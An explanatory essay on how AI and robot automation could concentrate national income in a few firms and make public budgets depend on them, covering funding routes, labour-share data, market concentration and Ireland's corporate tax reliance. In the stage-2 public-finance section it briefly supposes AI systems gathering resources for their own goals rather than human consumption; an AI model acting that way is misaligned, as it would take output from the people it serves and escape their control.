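# Concentrated ownership of automation and the risks of letting its owners finance public services

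## What it would mean for automation firms to pay for public services

In most rich countries, taxes on people's pay are the largest source of money for hospitals, schools, pensions and other public services. If AI systems and robots took over much of the paid work that people now do, that revenue would shrink, and a larger part of the country's income would go to the companies that own the machines. A government might then be paying its nurses and pensioners with money from five or six companies. If one of them had a bad year or decided to book its profits in another country, the health budget would fall short. A minister drafting a law that the companies disliked would have to consider that risk.

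As of December 2026, no government gets most of its money from AI companies, so any account of a country that does is a projection. Ireland has a much milder version of this dependence. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), an analysis for the country's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups, two in technology and one in medicines, paid 46% of Irish corporation tax in 2024, about €13 billion. Corporation tax brought in 21.5% of all Irish tax revenue in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). If that share held in 2024, the three groups supplied about a tenth of the country's taxes. A government can cover the loss of a tenth by borrowing, cutting spending or taxing someone else, but it is hard to see how it would cover the loss of six tenths.

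### Automation firms, the labour share and rent

An *automation firm* is a company that owns the AI models, computing capacity or robots that do work people used to do for pay. The developer of a model that handles an insurer's claims is an automation firm, and so is the owner of a fleet of driverless taxis. The insurer is not, since it only buys the service. A chipmaker that sells its chips to others is not one either, although it profits from the same boom.

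The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of companies, land and other property. When the insurer dismisses its claims staff and pays the developer instead, their wages become the developer's revenue, and the labour share falls unless the staff find similar pay elsewhere. The economists Korinek and Lockwood note in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the labour share has already declined in recent decades. Many economists expect AI to speed the decline.

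Economists use *rent* to mean income above what was needed to bring an asset or activity into use. Suppose a company would build and run a data centre for $100 million a year in revenue, which covers its costs and an ordinary return to its investors. If computing power is scarce and the company can charge $160 million, the extra $60 million is rent. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents in an AI economy to come from sources such as datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits in concentrated markets.

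Rent matters here because it is the money a firm can give up. A government could take most of the $60 million and the company would still have built the data centre. The company could also give the whole amount away and stay in business. If automation firms competed fiercely, there would be little rent to take or give away. Customers would get the gains as lower prices, and no handful of companies could pay for a health service by any method. The worry about a few large funders therefore applies only if rents are large, lasting and concentrated.

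### How rich countries pay for services now

Taxes in OECD countries averaged 33.7% of GDP in 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member. The provisional average for 2024 is 34.1%. Social security contributions made up 25.5% of the 2023 total, personal income tax 23.7%, and value added tax and other consumption taxes 31.3%. Taxes on company profits made up only 11.9%, and most of the rest came from property taxes.

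Personal income tax falls on dividends and pensions as well as wages, so the figures above do not show directly how much of the total comes from work. The OECD (2025) split the tax by type of income for 29 countries. Employees' earnings were the largest source in all of them and supplied more than 60% of the tax in 24. Income from capital supplied less than 5% in ten countries. Looking at all taxes, the European Commission (2026) attributes 51.5% of EU tax revenue in 2024 to labour, 26.8% to consumption and 21.6% to capital. The US federal government relies even more on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood put labour's share at about three quarters of federal revenue, a figure that seems to include tax on retirement income.

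In the average OECD country in 2023, personal income tax and social security contributions together equalled 17.0% of GDP, and corporate income tax equalled 3.8%. If a collapse in paid work halved the revenue from the first two and corporate income tax had to make up the whole loss, corporate income tax revenue would have to rise to 12.3% of GDP, more than three times its 2023 level.

Governments need not fund public services entirely from automation firms' profits. Korinek and Lockwood propose relying mainly on consumption taxes and leaving AI hardware and robots untaxed for now, so as not to discourage investment. (Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) Consumption taxes are collected on millions of purchases, but they offer less protection than they appear to against relying on a few payers. If many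 people lived on state benefits funded by automation firms, the tax on their purchases would only return to the state some of the money it had already collected from those firms.

### Four funding routes

A firm's money can reach public services by four routes: tax, publicly owned shares, gifts, and services the firm provides itself. These routes differ in who controls the money.

| Route | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the use | Who can stop the money |
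|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | The legislature sets the rate; profits determine the yield | The legislature | The legislature. A firm can only shrink what there is to tax |
| Publicly held shares | A law or deal fixes the stake; the company's board and the market determine what it yields | The government, or a fund under its own rules | The board, by paying no dividend; the government, by selling |
| Gifts | The firm | The firm, sometimes together with the recipient | The firm, unless it has bound itself in advance |
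| Direct provision | The firm | The firm; users choose among what it offers | The firm, and the service stops too |

Tax gives the payer the least say over how the money is spent. The OECD defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments", meaning that what a taxpayer gets back from government is not normally in proportion to what it paid. In the autumn of 2026, South Korea's finance ministry expected corporate tax to overtake income tax in 2027 for the first time since 2012, because a semiconductor boom had raised the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026). Politicians disagreed about how to use the extra revenue, but Samsung owed the same tax either way. According to Segye Ilbo's *반도체 호황 ‘서프라이즈’… 2026 세수 63조원 더 걷힌다* (2026), the president signalled that he wanted it for housing, jobs and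 affordable credit, while opposition legislators wanted to pay down the national debt first.

A profit tax raises nothing from a firm that makes no profit, whatever the rate. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical case in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly all the surplus, which would leave very little to tax as profit.

Shares pose a related problem, because a public fund can own a large part of a thriving company and receive no cash from it if the board prefers to build more data centres. The fund can sell shares, but then its income depends on their price. The US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the holding was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after a sell-off lasting a few weeks.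 A treasury could benefit from such gains, but it would be rash to promise them to hospitals in advance, because the government does not control the share price.

Shares can also give a government influence over the company. When Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, the country's AI minister said the deal gave Canadians "a seat at the table", BetaKit reported in *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*. The amount of influence depends on the votes attached to the shares. The government also writes the rules for Cohere, and it now wants the company's value to rise.

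Donors decide nearly everything about their gifts. OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million in May 2026 to help workers and communities through possible disruption from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Anthropic, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, committed $200 million to trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million to an early-career fellowship programme. Both donors chose the causes and the sums. The three commitments total less than a twentieth of what three companies paid Ireland in tax in a single year, so gifts on this scale can pay for experiments but not for health systems. A firm can limit its own discretion with a windfall clause, a promise to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large. Its power to stop the money then depends on how binding the promise is.

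Under direct provision, a company supplies the service itself instead of money. It might run clinics, or give every school an AI tutor hosted on its servers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now favours what he calls "universal basic compute", which Axios describes as access to AI's productive power in place of a fixed cash payment. A company that supplied this from its own machines would decide how much each person got and what they could do with it. OpenAI already provides support in kind on a small scale. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers cash grants for policy research, along with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Direct provision differs from ordinary government contracting, in which the state pays the company and can hire another. If the company withdraws, a ministry that has left its clinics to it may have neither the staff nor the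 patient records to carry on, whereas a ministry that loses a donor still has its nurses and buildings and can look for other money.

### Accountability to citizens and accountability to the state

*Accountability* is the ability of people affected by a decision to learn of it, demand reasons for it and penalize whoever made it. When automation firms pay for public services, the state has to be accountable to its citizens, and the firms have to be accountable to the state.

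Citizens hold a government to account through elections, courts and the press. If a hospital closes, they can find the decision in the budget, question the minister and vote the government out. The government's need for their taxes may also make it more accountable, and researchers study what happens without that need in *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from a resource rather than taxes on their citizens. The state holds a firm to account through inspectors who can demand its books, regulators who can ask why it withdrew a product, and courts that can fine it.

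Firms can answer to the state while the state fails to answer to its citizens, and the reverse can also happen. A government might own most of its country's automation firms, appoint their boards and collect their dividends. It would control the firms completely, but it would no longer need its citizens' earnings and might stop listening to them. Another government might be elected, open and responsive to voters, but get most of its revenue from three companies. Those companies could refuse to hand over their safety records and make it known that other countries would welcome them. Voters could replace that government, but its successor would have to deal with the same three companies.

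This makes remedies difficult, because a measure that repairs one relation can damage the other. A larger public stake in the firms, or a steeper tax on their rents, gives the state more control over them, but it also gives whoever controls the state an income that does not depend on the public's cooperation. Letting companies pay citizens directly avoids that danger but removes the money from the budget process, where citizens have some say over it. A patient at a company's free clinic cannot vote the company out and may have no contract to sue on.

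### Why a large taxpayer is not automatically a powerful one

The size of a company's tax bill does not by itself show how much power the company has over the government. Employees as a group pay about half of all tax in OECD countries, yet no single employee can bargain with the treasury. Bargaining becomes possible when payment is concentrated in a few companies, but concentration is not enough to give them power. A company must also be able to withhold its payment and make further payment conditional on what the government does, and the government must be unable to replace the money. This last condition is called *fiscal dependence*.

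A company cannot lawfully withhold tax it owes on profits already earned in a country, but it can make an *exit threat*, a credible warning that it will move, hold back investment or stop paying unless policy changes. The credibility of the warning depends on the business. AI services cross borders easily, as Korinek and Lockwood note, but data centres, their power lines and customers stay where they are. A country that taxes sales to its own residents has less to fear from a departure than one that taxes profits a company chooses to book there.

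Harm to the budget also differs from pressure on the government. Korean corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024 because the chip market slumped. The fall hurt the budget badly, but no company was using it to press a demand. Many of the dangers Cronin lists for Ireland are similar, such as a product that sells poorly, a change of leadership, or lower drug prices in the United States. Only some, such as relocation, are the companies' own choice.

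Large taxpayers may still have influence. Officials can work out for themselves how much revenue is at stake, and a ministry may soften a bill without hearing from any company. This kind of influence is hard to observe, and the size of a tax payment is poor evidence for or against it.

### Proposals and first steps in 2026

In 2026, companies and politicians proposed giving AI firms a larger role in public finance. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April, and in June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one that would hold half the stock of the large AI companies, first paying dividends to Americans and later financing health care, education and housing, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Sam Altman told Sanders that he could not support 50% but wanted the public to hold equity, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump,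 Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. President Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public".

Governments have bought shares in companies, though more for industrial strategy and security than to pay for public services. Mint counts 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term that involve stock or rights to acquire it, worth around $30 billion in total. Many of the companies work in minerals or quantum computing rather than AI.

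Anthropic has gone furthest in offering to pay. It says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, "including those that are not traditionally financed by private firms", but adds that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response that holds companies to the same standard. It reserves larger measures, such as new taxes, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing, for a future of unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

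## How automation could concentrate income in a few firms, and how far it has

A handful of automation firms could pay for a country's hospitals only if income moved from workers to the owners of machines, and if the owners' income collected in a few companies instead of spreading across thousands. The first can happen without the second, since competition may keep the owners' profits small.

### How income moves from workers to owners

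A job is made up of many tasks. An insurer's claims handler, for example, reads a form, checks it against the policy, calls the customer, spots a forged receipt and decides what to pay. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.) People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computation. That limit rises as computing improves.

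Settling a claim requires both reading the form and making a decision, so automating the reading can at first raise wages. Once machines read the forms, the handlers spend the whole day on calls and judgements, and the office settles more claims. Employers pay more for the remaining human work because it is now the bottleneck. As machines take over more tasks, the same number of people crowd into the few tasks left. Human work is then no longer scarce, and wages fall until an hour of it earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

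Korinek and Suh express this in equations. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the stock of capital, with one unit of labour. If capital and labour replace each other only with difficulty (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output is Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²) and the wage is w = (1 − Φ)² × Y². With ten units of capital, the equations give this path:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
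|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |

Wages more than quadruple and then fall by three quarters from their peak, while output keeps growing. The labour share falls throughout the table, even where wages are rising, so a falling labour share does not prove that pay is falling.

The table holds the stock of machines fixed, but in practice companies would build more, which would make human work scarce again and push wages up. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages can rise forever. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes simulations in which machines become able to do everything. If that takes twenty years, wages grow for a while but collapse before the twenty years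 are up. If it takes five, the collapse starts in year three. In another simulation, a burst of automation drives wages down, but they recover as investment catches up. The dates follow from the economists' assumptions and are not forecasts.

Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*, but not about labour's share of income. In this model, a worker's pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the work, and average pay ends up higher than before AGI. Labour's share of income still tends to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not grow with it. Markets in the model are competitive throughout, and the result does not require a few firms to own the computers, so labour could lose nearly all its share of income even without monopolies.

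### What has happened to the labour share so far

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the same year, output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0%. Workers' share of output fell while their pay rose slightly, as in the upper rows of the table.

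The record low in labour's share of US GDP should not be attributed to AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) traces the long decline partly to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad. Market power may be another cause. As Akimitsu recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, Autor and colleagues linked labour's decline to the growth of a few "superstar" firms that charge high markups. Barkai found that the shares of labour and of ordinary capital income fell together while pure profits rose, which is hard to explain by machines replacing people. If they are right, concentration can itself lower the labour share, and was doing so before AI chatbots went on sale.

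The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, expects labour's share of income to hold steady. Its argument in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* relies mainly on history. By the measure it uses, which differs from the bureau's, labour's share stayed largely between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, through the arrival of computers and the internet. Workers who lost jobs to machines moved into other occupations, including some that the machines had created. ITIF also calculates that labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% within one year, or to about 21% over ten years, before US tax revenue dropped below its starting level.

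The calculation shows less than it seems to. It compares revenue in dollars while the economy grows by about 4% a year, so a government whose revenue stayed flat for ten years would have lost about a third of it relative to the size of the economy. But ITIF also leaves out the extra tax from rising profits, which would reduce the loss. Neither point affects whether the labour share will fall, and ITIF's only evidence on that is the historical record.

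Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations recombine old elementary tasks, which gives a reason to doubt that the past pattern will continue. Writing instructions for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of setting a goal, drafting, reading the result and judging it. Machines that could do all of those tasks could do the new job as soon as it appeared. ITIF's case therefore depends on a lasting stock of tasks that machines cannot do cheaply, or that society reserves for people, as it might with the work of priests and judges. The opposing case depends on that stock running out, and a labour share of 53.0% is compatible with either case.

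### Why capital income might collect in a few firms

Suppose insurers pay their claims staff $100 million a year, and an AI system could do the same work for $30 million, including an ordinary return to investors. If only one developer has a good enough system, it can charge $90 million. The insurers save $10 million and the developer earns $60 million in rent. If four developers have equally good systems, they undercut each other until the price approaches $30 million. The insurers then save nearly $70 million and, because they compete with each other, pass most of it on to policyholders as lower premiums.

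The claims staff lose $100 million in wages in both cases, but only the lone developer earns much rent. Whether income becomes concentrated therefore depends on whether anything would keep the other three developers out.

The cost of training AI models could concentrate income in a few firms. A developer pays a large sum once to train a model and comparatively little each time someone uses it, so two companies serving the same customers pay the large sum twice. Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued early on that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, and the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman take a similar view in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Training costs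 are also growing. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts a training run for a leading model at roughly $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030.

A newcomer also needs chips and data centres. Large companies can reserve scarce capacity years ahead, and Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how their advantage grows as computing power yields better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more computing power. Some of these companies also own the office software, search engines and operating systems through which people use AI. A hospital that has fitted its records, security rules and staff training to one supplier will be reluctant to switch. Marciniak adds that several competing models may all run on the same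 company's cloud, so customers who can choose between models may still have very little choice of infrastructure.

Data could favour the same firms. Because anyone can copy information at almost no cost, its price in a competitive market falls towards zero. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) infer in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that most of its value will go to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale, and little to the journalists and researchers who produced it.

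The remaining possibility is that one company gains a lasting lead in capability. If its best model speeds up the company's research, a lead of a few months could grow. The company might then keep that model for its own use and sell a weaker one. How likely this is depends on how much of AI research machines can do and how quickly discoveries leak to competitors.

### How concentrated the industry is in 2026

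Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu applied this index to the whole AI supply chain in July 2026. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the market for AI models from 2023 to early 2026. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives newer market shares for cloud computing.

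| Market | Largest shares | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models through OpenRouter | Top firm 19% | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| AI models, early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, top four 81% | 2,086 | Du |
| Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,410 (2025) | TelecomTV; index from Akimitsu |
| Memory for AI chips | Top firm about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| AI chips | Top firm about 86% | not available | Akimitsu |
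| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |

The two figures for models disagree, and Akimitsu's is probably too low for judging who earns the money. It is based on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, so its customers can switch easily. The data also measure use rather than spending. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity there, often at very low prices. Du's figure has fallen steeply from 4,558 in early 2023, when OpenAI had 65% of the market. Du calls the present level moderate using a limit of 2,500, but the agencies have since lowered that limit, and the level is still high under the current one.

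A high index does not prove that a firm can overcharge, since a company may win a large share by being better than its rivals. Even so, the top and bottom of the table differ greatly. If rents go mainly to firms with the fewest rivals, makers of chips and chipmaking machines may receive more of them than automation firms do. The rents would also go to few countries, since American and Chinese organizations produce most of the leading models, TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. A government elsewhere could lose its tax revenue from wages and be unable to tax the profits.

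Market shares in cloud computing are still shifting. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. Anthropic, with 2% of the market, and SpaceX/xAI, with 3%, entered the top ten (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026). Companies that began as customers of the largest cloud providers are now their rivals, which is good for competition in cloud computing but gives model developers control of another part of the AI supply chain.

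In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, with money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. A new company with a good idea can evidently raise money in this industry, but a third developer might not be able to raise enough to match these two.

### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think it is a mistake to worry that a few developers will dominate AI. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model in recent years. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the invention on which today's language models are based, yet two start-ups overtook it. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

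Goldstein and Salib's central argument is that training the best model in the world is very expensive, but training an equally good one some months later is cheap. Better methods have halved the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. They suggest that the railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Each further gain in performance also takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, so a company that accepts a slightly weaker model can spend far less. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported spending just over $5 million to train a better model, V3. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method.

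They also doubt that training costs are large in the way that matters. A $1 billion training run is a huge sum, but a market worth many times that has room for several companies to pay it. As for data, developers now improve their models mainly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. What counts is the skill of the engineers who build the exercises, and a company with more users gains little. Finally, some customers prefer one model for programming and another for conversation, so no single firm can suit everyone. (This last point is double-edged, because a company with loyal customers can charge them more.)

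Goldstein and Salib illustrate the result with a scenario for 2045, in which world output has grown to $672 trillion and four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year. Fierce competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so together they earn $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. Taxing away all of that profit would add very little to the world's public budgets. With margins of 30%, the same companies would earn $12 trillion, or 1.8% of world output, so thirty times as much money would be available for public services even though the machines did the same amount of work.

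Goldstein and Salib limit the scenario to companies that sell models, leaving out chips and cloud computing. They acknowledge that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the surplus, which is a large exception because so few firms make the chips.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that competition has lowered prices more reliably for cheap models than for the best ones. Du finds that prices of economy models have halved about every 1.1 years, while prices of flagship models have not fallen steadily. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million tokens against $15 for OpenAI's o1, and Du infers that OpenAI's price had reflected market power more than cost. In the next quarter, though, the price of reasoning models in Du's data was back at $10. Competitors may eliminate the excess profit on each model within months, but the leaders could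 still earn a steady income if the same few companies keep producing the next one.

An open model can match the leading models without being cheaper to use. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, caught up with the leaders, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that it offered no clear economic advantage after accounting for its speed and the number of tokens it used. Many customers still pay several times the price of an open model, partly because switching is costly and partly because they want a supplier they can hold responsible. Other American firms, however, have moved work to Chinese models to save money, and a future open model might be both better and cheaper than any model on sale.

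*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* compares the likely outcome to the car market. Open models would do routine coding, drafting and retrieval at low prices, and the leaders would sell a luxury product to the minority who need it. The dispute is then about how much of the economy's work needs the best model available. Last year's model may be good enough for a claims department, and AI companies would earn little excess profit there. But if companies in drug research or finance lose out whenever a rival has a better model, they will pay very high prices for the newest one. Even a free model needs expensive computers to run on, and Vincent and colleagues add that open models spread power only if people without much capital can make money from them.

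### Anthropic's revenue, losses and market value

Anthropic shows how far apart sales, profits and market value can be. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Some of the money that customers pay for Claude therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centres. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

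The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic can afford it only if sales keep growing very fast.

Investors expect leading AI firms to make large profits. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in its February funding round and roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The later valuation reflects investors' guess about profits over many years. Anthropic would have to make $70 billion a year for its annual earnings to equal 4% of that price. Corporate income tax applies only to profits a company has already made, and companies can usually deduct earlier losses, so the first profitable years may bring in little revenue. Shareholders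 generally owe US tax on the rise in their shares' value only when they sell.

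## How public budgets come to rest on a few taxpayers

When wages shrink as a share of national income, a government has to raise more of its money from other sources. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes would still raise money at two stages of automation. In stage 1, machines do most of the work, but people own the machines and spend the income. In stage 2, AI systems also absorb a growing share of economic output for purposes other than human consumption.

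| | Taxes on labour | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1 | Negligible | Main source | Supporting |
| Stage 2 | Negligible | Negligible | Main source |

### Stage 1: taxing what people spend

Raising the tax rate on wages cannot make up for a falling labour share. Let *s* be labour's share of output, and suppose people work *ε* percent less when the part of their pay they keep falls by 1%. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is *s* / (1 + *εs*). If *ε* is 0.5 and labour's share is 60%, the ceiling is 46% of output. If labour's share is 20%, the ceiling is 18%, and reaching it takes a tax rate of 91%. OECD governments now collect about 34% of GDP from all taxes. Labour taxes could still bring in more money than today if output grew fast enough, but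 the cost of public services tends to grow with the economy.

Owners of machines pay a consumption tax, as workers do. A tax that adds 25% to every price takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. If the rate never changes, nobody gains by spending now instead of later, so the tax does not discourage investment. A tax on the ordinary return to capital does discourage investment, because it falls more heavily on people who save. In the model, a government can always replace such a tax with a higher consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off.

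Korinek and Lockwood then consider an economy without labour, in which people differ only in the wealth they started with. A very high consumption tax, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would make their living standards almost equal without reducing investment. In practice, the tax would run into trouble well before the rate got that high, because people would evade it or do for themselves what they would otherwise buy. Raising all of today's US tax revenue from consumption would already take a rate of about 37.5%. Once a government can push the rate no higher, a tax on ordinary returns to capital becomes worthwhile even though it reduces investment. Taxing rents is better at either stage, provided that officials can tell them apart from the reward for a risky investment that paid off.

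All this depends on the owners spending their income. An owner who puts every dollar of profit into new data centres pays no consumption tax that year. In the model, this only delays the tax, since the owner or the heirs will spend the money eventually. A government could borrow in the meantime, but only if lenders believed that the spending would come.

### Stage 2: the harvesting problem

For stage 2, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy and spends nothing on human consumption. This could happen if a few people owned the whole industry and, already having everything they wanted to buy, put nearly all their profit back into machines. It could also happen if AI systems gathered resources for their own goals. In either case, people would live entirely on what the government took from the entity.

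Suppose the entity starts the year with capital of 1,000. It produces output, uses some for its own purposes, and has 1,200 left. The government takes a share of this for people to consume, and the rest becomes next year's capital. A higher tax lets people consume more now but leaves less capital to grow. Korinek and Lockwood compare the capital to a growing tree and ask how much to harvest each year.

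In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. With a common estimate of 0.96 for *β*, the rate is 4%. It depends only on human patience, not on the entity's productivity or goals. The rate applies to the whole 1,200, not just to the year's gain of 200, so the government would take 48, or 24% of the gain.

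The result depends on what people want. If they dislike large differences between poor years and rich ones, fast growth is a reason to take more now, because later generations will be rich anyway. Under a standard assumption about the strength of this dislike, and with the example's 20% growth, the rate rises from 4% to about 11%, and people receive 132 in the first year instead of 48. Yearly payments at the 4% rate become larger than those at the 11% rate only in year 15.

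The formula gives the right rate if the government can collect the tax. The model has a single taxpayer, which cannot move abroad, hide its assets or bargain over the rate. A real government would have to collect from the people or companies that controlled the machines, and the more closely the economy resembled stage 2, the fewer of them there might be. Existing corporate taxes are a starting point, but a harvesting tax would have to reach the ordinary return to capital, which those taxes roughly exempt by letting companies deduct depreciation and interest.

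### A budget before and after automation

Total revenue can stay the same but become much more fragile. In an invented example, a government collects 100 before automation, half of it from taxes on labour. Afterwards it still collects 100, but half comes from taxes on profits, and three automation firms pay 30 of the total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | 50 | 15 |
| Taxes on consumption | 30 | 25 |
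| Taxes on profits | 10 | 50 |
| Other revenue | 10 | 10 |
| *Part of the total paid by the three firms* | *2* | *30* |
| Loss if the three firms pay a third less | 0.7 | 10 |
| Rise in labour taxes needed to cover the loss | 1.3% | 67% |
| Rise in everyone else's payments needed to cover it | 0.7% | 14% |

A fall of one third is not extreme for a profit tax. If a firm has sales of 100 and costs of 70, a 10% drop in sales with no change in costs cuts its profit from 30 to 20. Before automation, a government could lose a third of the tax from all three firms with little effect on its budget. Afterwards, the same loss would leave it having to replace a tenth of its budget. The largest firm alone pays 15, so the government would lose more revenue if that firm made a loss for one year than if profits fell by a third at all three.

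Cutting benefits would narrow the gap by less than the amount cut, because recipients pay part of their benefits back in consumption tax. If the tax adds 20% to prices and recipients spend everything they get, the government has to cut benefits by 12 to narrow the gap by 10.

No single figure measures fiscal dependence. The share of revenue that comes from the largest taxpayers is the easiest to find, but it doesn't show whether other taxpayers could replace that money. The increase in other taxes needed to replace it comes closer to showing this, as does the budget balance without it. It also matters whether the largest taxpayers' profits fall together. Revenue from three companies that sell AI services to the same customers is less secure than revenue from a software company, a drug maker and a bank of the same size.

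The example assumes that total revenue stays constant, which may be optimistic. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated an average OECD country under six scenarios, which they do not offer as predictions. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the loss reached 28% when they included the cost of supporting displaced workers. Most OECD countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so revenue falls when income shifts from wages to profits. Even if revenue stays roughly flat, a government could come to depend on far fewer taxpayers.

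### Ireland

Ireland already gets a large share of its tax from a few companies, even though its people are still at work. Revenue's *Corporation Tax* (2026), the Irish tax authority's annual analysis, puts corporation tax receipts for 2025 at €32.9 billion, excluding one-off receipts from a European court ruling on Apple's taxes. That was almost a third of the tax paid to the central exchequer. (The OECD's figure of 21.5% for 2023 is lower partly because it counts social insurance contributions in total tax.) Of the 84,591 companies that paid corporation tax, 267 paid 82% of it.

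The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid about 43% of corporation tax in 2025, according to The Journal's *It wouldn't take much to wobble the country's finances right now*. They are probably Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly. On that estimate, they supplied about a seventh of exchequer tax. Ireland's finance ministry calls corporation tax "excess" if activity in the domestic economy cannot explain it, and estimates the excess at €18.8 billion for 2026. Without that money, the government's surplus of around €8 billion would be a deficit of almost €11 billion.

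The largest payers can change quickly. The ten companies that paid most in 2022 paid €13.0 billion that year and €11.0 billion the next. Pfizer was among the biggest payers during the pandemic but no longer is, according to The Irish Times' *Budget day looms amid first hints of uncertainty over corporation tax* (2026). Total receipts grew anyway because other companies paid more. Cronin thinks another American drug company replaced the one that fell out of the top three. Ireland was lucky that other companies made up the loss, and they may not do so next time.

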